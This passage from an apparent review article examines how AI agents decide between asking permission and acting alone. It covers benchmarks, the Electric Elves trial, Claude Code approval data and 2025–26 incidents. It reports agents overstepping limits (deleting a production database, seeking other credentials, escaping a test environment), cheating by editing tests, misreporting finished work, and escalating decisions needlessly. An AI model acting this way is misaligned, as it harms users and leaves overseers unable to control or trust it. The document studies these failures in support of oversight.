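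The researchers then divided the decision among specialists. One model looked for breaches of policy, another for hidden harm and a third for a need for oversight, and a final model read their advice and decided. Needless escalation rose to 28.3% on average, and accuracy fell to 55.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the extra caution prevented some mistakes, as its decisions to comply were correct 96.3% of the time, up from 91.6%. But it also escalated 56.1% of the decisions it should have made itself, up from 7.2%.

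Sheshanarayana and Magar caution that this result may come from their design, because each specialist was looking for a reason not to comply. They also ran each combination of model and design only once, and most of the models were small or already old by 2026. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who wants to make an agent safer by adding reviewers. Needless requests on that scale could lead a commander to stop reading them, and a learner that gets no replies could learn to stop asking.

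*AgentAbstain* tests whether models act when they should stop, and stop when they should act, using pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, which differs by a small change such as a missing detail, two conflicting records, or a tool that fails partway through. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random passes at most 25% of pairs on average.

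The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the 263 pairs, and 13 models passed fewer than half. Some agents recognised the problem only after doing something they couldn't undo. One cancelled a traveller's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Blue-17 would make a similar mistake if it overwrote a peer's software and then asked whether the peer was compromised.

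The same Gemini model had one of the highest violation rates in the tests by Li and colleagues. An agent can evidently be good at noticing that a task is faulty but poor at giving up a target. A high score for knowing when to stop therefore does not show that an agent will ask permission when asking might keep it from succeeding.

### A channel for reporting problems

Agents may behave better if they have a legitimate option when they are stuck. In 2025, Francesca Gomez tested this in a scenario where an agent might resort to blackmail. Across ten leading models, an escalation channel reduced the rate of harmful actions from 38.73% to 1.21%. Gomez (2026) recounts this result in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, a follow-up study of more ordinary misconduct.

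Gomez's 2026 study used nine programming problems with faulty tests. Some tests, for instance, rejected correct solutions because they accepted only one of several valid answers. An agent could still write an honest solution, or it could cheat by editing the tests or writing the expected answers into its program. Gomez gave some agents a tool for reporting problems to human reviewers, some a written policy against cheating, some both and some neither. Each of the eight models made 45 attempts under each condition.

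| What the agent had | Attempts with cheating | Attempts with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | No tool |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | No tool |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% |

The tool and the policy worked best together. With both, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, and the share of problems solved did not fall noticeably. Agents that sent a report almost never cheated in the same attempt. The policy alone reduced cheating more than the tool alone, so just providing a reporting channel is a fairly weak safeguard.

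The effect of the channel is also hard to separate from the effect of the advice that came with it. The instructions told agents that reporting was always better than cheating, and those given both the tool and the policy also learned that reporting would not count as failure. In terms of the earlier theory, Gomez gave the agents a bonus for asking, through encouragement in the instructions instead of reward. She acknowledges this and suggests describing the tool neutrally to isolate the channel's effect.

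The effect held even though no human reviewer replied during the attempt. But the tool did return an automatic receipt, which confirmed that the report was in a queue for review and told the agent it need not try any further. This leaves open whether the effect would survive without any response. Blue-17 gets no receipt when a request fails, and the malware is still on the device.

Each attempt also started afresh, so no agent could find out that its earlier reports had led to nothing. The results suggest that a model doesn't need a human reply to start using a channel. They don't show what it would do after fifty receipts and no repaired tests. Researchers could test this by replacing the receipt with a time-out, and then by giving the agent a record of earlier unanswered reports. Removing the receipt would probably matter even without any learning, because the agent would no longer have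 permission to stop.

The experiment couldn't measure how often agents would report faults that weren't there, because they had no reporting tool on the nine sound problems. Of the 154 reports, 153 identified the real fault, but all 154 were about faulty problems. The nine faulty problems also differed greatly in how much they tempted agents to cheat. Gomez describes the evidence that her results generalise as suggestive.

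### Could the tests be misleading?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from one that thinks its actions are real. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave three agents 12 routine office tasks involving sensitive data. No agent completed all the tasks both correctly and safely. The researchers noticed from the records that agents sometimes behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation.

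The two institutes had tried to prevent this by using the same kinds of tool connections as real deployments, disguising local addresses, adjusting dates to fit the story, and leaving irrelevant files for the agent to sort through. Lee and colleagues similarly filled their simulated organisations with 1,301 employees and more than 8,000 chat messages. These measures probably help, but they can't prove that a model mistook the test for a real deployment.

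It isn't clear which way recognition would bias the results. A model that recognises a test might break fewer rules than it would at work, to make a good impression, or it might break more because it treats changing imaginary patients' records as harmless. Comparisons within one benchmark are more reliable than absolute rates, since a model is about as likely to recognise the test in either version. For this reason, the comparison between a rule in a document and the same rule from a user seems fairly reliable. Gomez's comparison is less reliable, because a policy against cheating and a tool for reporting faulty tests may reveal what the experimenter is looking for.

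The scenarios are also artificial. Li and colleagues and Lee and colleagues deliberately made it impossible, or very difficult, for an agent to succeed fully without breaking a rule. Their figures measure what agents do in that position, not how often they would face it at work. Li and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of failures in use. Small changes in the story can also have large effects. In two of their scenarios, the agent checked experimental data against a statistical threshold and wrote up the result. Violations occurred in 66.7% of runs when the write-up was for a journal and 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. An average over 40 scenarios therefore depends heavily on which 40 the researchers chose.

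Errors by model judges seem a smaller problem for most of the main comparisons. Lee and colleagues measured violation rates with code that checked whether the protected item had changed, and used a model judge only to study how violations happened and what the agents reported. McCauley and colleagues compared their judges with human labels on 300 responses and found no disagreements about whether a model had passed. In 96.5% of runs, at least three of the four judges used by Li and colleagues agreed on whether a violation had occurred, but no human checked the scores, and four similar models could make the same errors.

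Baek and colleagues found gaps in how their judges interpreted what agents had done. They also note that an agent that fails early looks safe because it never reaches the step where it could leak anything, so they count such cases separately. A test of whether agents ask for approval would need the same precaution. Otherwise, an agent that failed before reaching a deletion step would get credit for not deleting anything without permission.

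## A seven-month field trial of office agents

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute put agents to work in its own office, rather than in the invented office of a benchmark. The system, Electric Elves, gave each user a software assistant called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday dealt with the other users' Fridays and often had to decide what to do when its user was slow to answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe how the first version failed and what they built instead.

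If a user was running late, Friday could postpone the meeting and tell the other Fridays, which told their users. It could also volunteer its user to give a talk, order lunch, and post the user's location on a web page. It sent its questions to a workstation, a Palm handheld or a mobile phone.

The most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, but took an average of about five minutes to answer at a workstation and an hour on a handheld, while colleagues might already be waiting in the meeting room. Users took about two days to decide whether to give a talk. Nobody was jamming the messages, so a user who didn't answer was usually just busy or walking across campus.

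### Two decision trees and a time-out

The first Friday learned from its user with C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in an answer. Whenever Friday had to make a decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do. C4.5 used these replies to build a tree for choosing which action to take. Friday also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future, and C4.5 used those replies to build a second tree for deciding when to ask.

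Friday therefore learned when to ask from what its user said, not from whether asking had worked. An unanswered question presumably added nothing to either tree, so the first Friday would not have learned that requests were fruitless, which is what De Lucia and colleagues feared Blue-17 would learn. It had the opposite fault in that, when the second tree indicated that it should ask, it asked and then waited indefinitely, wasting the time of colleagues who had turned up for the meeting.

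The researchers added a time limit, so Friday acted alone if the user didn't reply within five minutes. Performance improved, but Scerri and colleagues describe four "dramatic failures" that occurred once the system was running around the clock.

Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had drawn too broad a rule from its training examples. Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to decide alone. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give, because it had generalised from a few examples and the time-out let it act on the result.

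In the remaining case, a Friday agent postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, and any one delay might have been sensible. But the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else, and the agent didn't plan far enough ahead to determine that one long delay would be better.

More training might have fixed the over-generalising, though Scerri and colleagues think that would have taken a very large amount of data. The time-out was a different kind of fault. It gave Friday the decision in exactly the cases where the second tree had assigned it to the user. It must also have run out often. The researchers assume that a user who hasn't answered yet is as likely to answer in the next minute as in any other. On that assumption, the average reply times above mean that about 37% of questions to a workstation and 92% of questions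 to a handheld would have gone unanswered after five minutes.

The "local decision" that the NATO design allows after silence has a similar weakness.

### Asking, buying time and acting

The researchers replaced the trees with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence of steps that ends when somebody makes the decision. Friday can give the decision to its user, take it back, or change the arrangements to gain time. For example, it might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no reply comes, ask again, and then decide alone.

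To compare sequences, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected value of each. The sequence "ask, then act alone after time T" has the value

V = Σ p(t) × [Q_user(t) − W(t)] + [1 − P(T)] × [Q_Friday(T) − W(T)]

where the sum runs over every moment t up to T. (The original has an integral in place of the sum.) Here p(t) is the probability that the reply comes at time t, and P(T) is the probability that it comes by time T. Q_user and Q_Friday are the expected values of a decision by the user and by Friday, including the harm from mistakes. W is the cost to the team of having waited until then.

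Suppose, purely for illustration, that the user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 6. Friday will wait five minutes. Any reply that comes in time comes after two minutes, when waiting has cost the team 1, and by five minutes it has cost 3. If q is the probability of a reply within five minutes, then

V = q × (10 − 1) + (1 − q) × (6 − 3) = 3 + 6q

Acting at once is worth 6, so Friday should ask only if q is above 0.5. A higher probability of a reply makes the user's better decision more likely and a wasted wait less likely. At a workstation, q is about 0.63 and asking is worth 6.8. On a handheld, q is about 0.08 and asking is worth 3.5, so Friday should act at once.

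That is acceptable when Friday's decision is nearly as good as the user's. For an important meeting, the researchers estimate that the user's decision might be worth ten times as much. If Friday's is worth only 1, acting at once is worth 1, and asking on a handheld for five minutes is worth −1.1. Both are poor. But suppose Friday can postpone the meeting by an hour at a price of 2, and nobody minds waiting during that hour. The chance of a reply rises to about 0.63, and the sequence is worth

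0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 1 − 2 = 4.7

Delaying to give the user more time to answer adds little if the user would have answered soon anyway, and is wasted if the user is very unlikely to answer at all. In an example that Scerri and colleagues plot, a delay helps most when the chance of a reply is between these extremes. They also prove that no fixed number of delays is best in every setting.

The new Friday found its sequence with a Markov decision process, the model of situations, actions and probabilities described earlier. Each meeting had 2,800 possible situations, defined by factors such as the time, the user's location and any reply so far. A standard algorithm worked out the best action in each. The designers supplied the probabilities and rewards, so this Friday planned its behaviour from a model instead of learning it from past decisions.

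The plan deals with each of the earlier failures. A wrong cancellation carries a large penalty, so Friday asks before it cancels an important meeting. One long delay carries a smaller penalty than many short ones, and each further delay carries a larger one than the last. The penalty for a fourth delay is infinite, which effectively bans it. When Friday's judgement is unreliable, it can use a delay to gain time instead of having to guess when a time limit runs out.

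The table gives the values Scerri and colleagues calculated from their estimates for four situations, and what the planner chose. The user participated actively in the small meeting and passively in the large one.

| Meeting and user's location | Act at once | Ask, then act alone | Ask, postpone, then act alone | The planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user in office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 | Postpone twice, ask, postpone, act alone |
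| Small, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 | Postpone twice, ask, act alone |
| Large, user in office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 | Postpone twice, ask, act alone |
| Large, user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 | Postpone twice, ask, act alone |

When the user was away from a large meeting, asking first was no better than acting at once. Asking and waiting forever, as the first version of Friday did, scored −277 at best and far worse in the other cases. The size of these losses depends on the assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, but a loss from waiting forever is consistent with what happened.

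Scerri and colleagues say that the planner's choices match the formula's almost exactly, apart from the delays at the start. Those delays are a large exception, since the planner postponed the meeting twice before asking in all four cases. Still, their explanation is reasonable. The planner accounted for users moving around and for the information it would gain by waiting, which the simpler formula left out.

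A single sequence of asking and acting can be enough when conditions hardly vary. The group used auctions to assign its research talks. The Fridays bid for their users, and an agent decided when to stop waiting for more bids or for the team leader's choice. The researchers replaced this agent's planner with three lines of code that always asked the leader first and then acted alone, at a time that depended on the number of bids. In records of three real auctions, the planner had closed with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time left, and the short program would have closed with 26%, 20% and 23% left. Conditions varied much more between meetings. The researchers calculated that asking the user, waiting five minutes and then acting alone works well when Friday's decision is nearly as good as the user's, and very badly when it is much worse.

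### Rules that users could set

Users sometimes knew things that weren't in the designers' model. One user might know that she always answered if she was in her office when a meeting was due to start. Others didn't want Friday to move meetings into their lunch hour. Few people could express such knowledge as probabilities and rewards.

Friday might eventually have learned these things, but Scerri and colleagues point out that this could take an arbitrarily large number of interactions, and until then Friday would act without knowledge its user already had. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, add that people who deal with agents want guarantees of safety, which may go beyond what the agent calculates to be the best behaviour. People would want these guarantees even from an agent that had finished learning, if its reward left out something the user cared about.

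The researchers let users set four kinds of rule:

- A forbidden state is a situation that Friday must have no chance of reaching, such as a meeting rescheduled to noon.
- A forbidden action is something Friday must not do in a particular situation.
- A required state is a situation that Friday must be certain to reach.
- A required action is something Friday must be certain to do in a particular situation, which means it must also be certain to get there.

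The planner first looks for actions that break no prohibition, then for those that satisfy the most requirements. It compares expected rewards only among the actions that are left, so no reward, however large, can justify a breach. If a prohibition and a requirement conflict, the prohibition takes priority, and the system can detect the conflict and tell the user.

The planner excludes any action with even a small chance of leading to a forbidden situation. If a user forbids meetings at noon, for example, Friday may not postpone an 11:45 meeting by 15 minutes. Friday must also avoid any situation in which it would have no permitted action, so a prohibition can rule out earlier actions too. Suppose a user's rules forbid everything Friday could do after postponing a meeting twice. The second postponement is then forbidden. If that leaves Friday with nothing it may do after the first postponement,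 the first is forbidden as well.

Requirements spread backwards as well, but an action satisfies one only if every possible outcome leads to what the user required. If Friday could loop forever, the planner counts the requirement as unmet.

One rule in the researchers' example required Friday to ask five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the others whether its user would attend. Users could write such a rule as a ban on every action except asking, so that Friday couldn't postpone, announce anything or wait. A ban is better than a required action because it applies only if the situation arises. A required action would oblige Friday to make sure that the situation came about, and Friday can't guarantee that its user will be in the office at three o'clock.

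Such a rule would keep Friday asking even if it estimated no chance of a reply. Like a shield, the rule can't produce an answer. A ban that covers only one moment lets Friday act alone soon afterwards, while a ban that lasts until the user replies could bring back the endless waiting of the first design. The user has to choose between the two bans, much as a designer has to choose a fallback rule.

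Pynadath and Tambe prove that their algorithm enforces the rules correctly. As with a shield, the proof covers only what the model includes.

Even with the rules, Friday did most of the planning. The users supplied ten distinct rules in total, and nobody was willing or able to write that many alone. Applying all ten to one version of the meeting problem removed 1,180 of 2,760 situations from consideration and cut planning time by 28%, because the planner had fewer options to compare.

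### Seven months of use

The figures below describe the second version of Friday, because regular use by several people began only after the planner had replaced the decision trees. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, usually with five to ten Fridays running at once. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings in total, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others.

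For most users, about half the meetings were delayed, counting those cancelled for travel and similar reasons. Friday usually made at least half of these delays on its own, and people made the rest. Seven auctions decided who would give research talks. The agent closed five, and a person stepped in twice, for exceptional reasons such as a first-time visitor. Only one auction received bids from all nine users, and one closed with just four, so the system could reach decisions when some people hadn't responded.

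Scerri and colleagues report that group members sent very few emails about late meetings and that none of the four earlier failures happened again. Friday's remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking its user a few minutes sooner than necessary. People also changed their habits to suit the software. Some preferred to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others felt they had less privacy now that a web page showed where they were.

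This is good evidence that the second design was usable, but weaker evidence that its decisions were good. All three authors used the system they were judging. Tambe and Pynadath had suffered from the first version's mistakes, so they would probably have noticed a repeat, but they also had a stake in the new version's success. The article doesn't give the number of wrong decisions or compare the group with one that had no Fridays. It acknowledges that user feedback is too subjective to establish whether the decisions were the best possible. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be credited to any single change.

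The group was small, and its members could correct most mistakes in person. They could also postpone a meeting, but malware keeps spreading while an agent waits for its commander to answer. Blue-17 could gain some time with its honeypot, but only while the attacker stayed in it.

The trial also didn't measure whether Friday asked its users fewer questions as the months went by. The article plots daily messages between the agents, which fell during holidays and examinations, but it doesn't count Friday's questions or give the share that users answered.

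A separate calculation is more relevant to the problem of learning to stop asking. Scerri and colleagues recomputed Friday's policy with longer and longer average reply times. Friday asked in fewer situations as reply times grew, with a fairly sharp drop at one point, and if replies took long enough it made every decision itself. When the penalty for asking was smaller, Friday would sometimes ask even if it expected a long wait.

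This is the same threshold as in the earlier theory, but here the designers intended it. They also gave Friday the expected reply time for each location, so asking a user became worthwhile again as soon as she returned to her desk. The group never ran a version of Friday that had to estimate reply times from its own unanswered questions.

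## Reports on AI agents in use, 2025 and 2026

Developers of coding agents now publish figures on agents' requests for permission and users' replies, which the software can log. The Electric Elves trial lacked such figures. Companies have also disclosed a growing number of cases in which agents exceeded their authority, but they usually don't say whether the agent could have asked anyone first.

### Approving, interrupting and asking

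Anthropic's Claude Code used to require the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people used it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

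These two trends are compatible. A user who approves every step can object before it happens, while one who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and step in. Anthropic therefore interprets the change as a new way of supervising rather than less supervision. But The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, notes that some users may have been changing a default they disliked. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

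The agent also asks questions besides its permission prompts. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which reproduces Anthropic's summary, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent stopped to ask questions more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* lists the agent's most common reasons for stopping: to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to request diagnostic information (21%) and to clarify a vague request (13%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context (32%) or because the agent seemed stuck or slow (17%).

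This is good evidence that a working agent can keep using a channel when someone is there to answer. It is weaker evidence about authority, because most of the listed questions are requests for information or a preference, and an agent could ask many such questions and still delete something without permission. The count also leaves out times when the agent should have asked and didn't.

### When approval becomes a habit

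Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high rate is not alarming in itself, because most of the commands are probably harmless. But a quarter of interactive sessions now start with prompts switched off, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.

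Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people read the prompts. The testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment, and at one point the vendor replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

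The testers may have been careless because none of their own code was at risk, although they knew someone was evaluating them. This does not explain the decline during a session as well, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

In the earlier theory, an agent stopped asking because its requests failed. Here nearly every request succeeds, and the person learns that reading them is usually fruitless. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, so someone who approved everything unread would rarely give a different answer and would save a lot of time. The agent has no reason to stop asking, but an approval no longer shows that anyone judged the action, even though the logs would show the chain of command working properly.

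Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections may concern taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read a request when it is infrequent and their answer matters. One request to approve a course of action might therefore be more useful to a commander than many requests to approve its steps.

Anthropic responded by removing most of the questions put to the user. In auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, a second model checks actions that could do harm and blocks the risky ones. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. If no one is present at that point, the program ends.

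The checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, accepts that having to confirm actions constantly wears people out, but notes that the other 11% would still have gone through. The checker missed 17% of a smaller, harder set of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

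Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions. All these figures come from Anthropic, which was explaining a change to its own product. A commander would most want to know whether users read the remaining questions more carefully once there were fewer, but neither article reports this.

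### Whose instructions an agent accepts

A coding agent usually has one user, but in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents an owner and let other people talk to them too. The researchers ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, messaging and a lasting memory. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, used email and the chat service Discord, and could edit the files that held its operating instructions.

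For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some trying to help them and others trying to make them fail. The paper presents eleven case studies of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, and accepted someone posing as their owner. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. Agents resisted other attempts, for example by refusing to help forge emails and rejecting some manipulation.

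The agents' reports were also unreliable. In several cases, an agent said it had finished a job when the state of its machine showed that it had not. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program to protect a secret, but did not properly check that the secret was gone. An owner who read only the agent's messages would have thought the problem was solved.

All of these agents could contact their owners and often did. They answered routine email themselves and referred suspicious messages to their owners over Discord. They rarely used the framework's scheduling features to work independently, and tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act alone. Shapira and colleagues warn that the scheduler was faulty for much of the study, which may partly explain this behavior, although it continued after the researchers updated the software.

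There is no sign here that the agents learned to stop asking, although their memory and editable instructions would have let them. This is a weak test, because people started most of the agents' actions, so someone was usually around to reply. The agents had more obvious trouble deciding whose reply counted. Blue-17 rejects messages with invalid signatures, and a similar check would have helped these agents more than a better sense of when to ask.

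The study can't show how common the failures are, because its participants were looking for them. Shapira and colleagues note that one concrete example is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. During an internal test, the model found a better way to train a small language model, which was the task in a public contest. OpenAI had told it to post the result only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions called for a submission to a public GitHub page. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past a restriction on outside access to do so.

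OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it. This is a mild example of an irreversible action.

The model could presumably have returned to the user, because OpenAI's earlier models did so when a restriction stopped them. OpenAI attributes the difference to persistence. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within limits for longer. Neither explanation involves unanswered requests. An agent can evidently stop keeping to a limit within a single task because it loses track of it, without reward having taught it to do so.

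OpenAI says that a model working over long periods can "learn the blind spots of an approval system". Its example is a model that worked around a control while telling the user it was doing so. That model in a sense learned how to get past a control, which is different from learning that asking for approval is useless.

OpenAI paused access, built tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can stop it and alert the user. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

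The second OpenAI case is closer to the 2019 warning. In September 2026, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal). In some tests the model went beyond its task without checking back, and in some it misreported what it had done.

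Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had improved at avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is complete. Training against stopping early may have also discouraged stopping to ask, since both leave the job unfinished for the moment, but this is a guess. If so, the model learned to stop asking in almost the sense De Lucia and colleagues meant, though because of the reward instead of a jammed link. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause, and the published accounts don't report how often the model had asked in training or what happened when it did.

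The decline followed an improvement reported in OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which described the preceding model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, ran into an ordinary credential problem and decided to fix it alone. It used access meant for something else and deleted the company's production database, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's internal incident log describes a similar case that did not end in such damage, in which an agent met a login error and looked for other credentials "rather than asking for permission".

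In both cases the agent treated getting past an obstacle as part of the job. Lee and colleagues measured similar behaviour when they told agents not to stop, and it can occur without a history of failed requests. Coding agents normally have a user they can ask, but neither account makes clear whether the user was available.

### Cases disclosed in the autumn

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model had been making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never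 reached investigators.

This was more a gap in the instructions than a breach of them. Another case in the same disclosure looks like a clear breach. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that an agent submitted a federal form after being told not to. The press accounts don't mention anyone either agent could have asked. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour.

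Later that month, an automated security tool called ARTEX got into the systems of WorkOS, an American technology company, while a researcher was testing the tool. It took customers' contact details and parts of their sales and support conversations. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that the first confirmed access came on 25 October and that WorkOS noticed on 30 October, after the download had finished. The researcher came forward, called it an accident and said he had deleted the data. Nobody has published how the tool left its test environment, or whether it could check its target with him.

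In November, TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* described a coding assistant that exposed company passwords in ten sessions over three weeks. The assistant eventually told its user what it had done and recommended replacing the passwords. The security company that found the case says that agents don't retain rules between sessions. Such an agent also can't learn from weeks in which nobody objects, unless it keeps notes or its developer trains a later version on records of its use.

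People also failed to pass problems upward. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised communication between agents. A letter from Rep. Casar's office says that OpenAI's report acknowledges this, and that nobody reported its significance up the chain. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the response, which included a two-week pause in some training, tighter isolation and more monitoring.

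In another incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI model in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That delay is tolerable for a chatbot query but would be too long to stop an agent from deleting files.

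### What the reports leave uncounted

Only a few of these disclosures include the number of runs examined. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found six runs, about one in 23,500, in which a model had gained, or helped to gain, unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. KRDO reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%.

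The second rate is almost 2,000 times the first, but the tests differed too much for a fair comparison. The institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, and the two reviews may have counted different things. Both reviews covered cybersecurity tests, in which agents are assigned to attack something, so neither gives a rate for office work.

Cross cites a survey by Salt Security, a vendor, in which nearly half of the security and technology professionals surveyed reported a confirmed or suspected unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. That figure combines confirmed cases with suspicions and doesn't show how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

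The incidents companies find also depend on where they look. Anthropic's July review, which began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, covered cybersecurity tests. The false murder tip, sent twelve days before Anthropic published the results, came from a different kind of test and was not discovered until late September. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, so the published cases may be a small and unusual selection.

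Until recently, companies mostly chose what to publish. After the murder tip, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer protection agency, said that disclosure was "not optional", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). A duty to report incidents would reduce this selection, but the reports would still leave out runs without incidents.

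The causes given in these accounts are also explanations after the fact. "Overeager", "persistent" and "lazy" describe how the behaviour looked to reviewers, but a deletion could result from a forgotten instruction, a badly written one or a reward for finishing the task. Brinsa objects to "rogue" because it draws attention away from whoever gave the agent its access. He notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, refuses to treat agents as independent actors. OpenAI replayed some of its failures with new safeguards, which tested whether the safeguards caught the behaviour but not what had caused it.

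To detect that an agent has learned to stop asking, a developer would need logs of the requests it made before anything went wrong, including which ones got an answer. Some developers probably have such logs already. Incident reports can't replace them, because they would leave out an agent that had stopped asking but happened to choose well.
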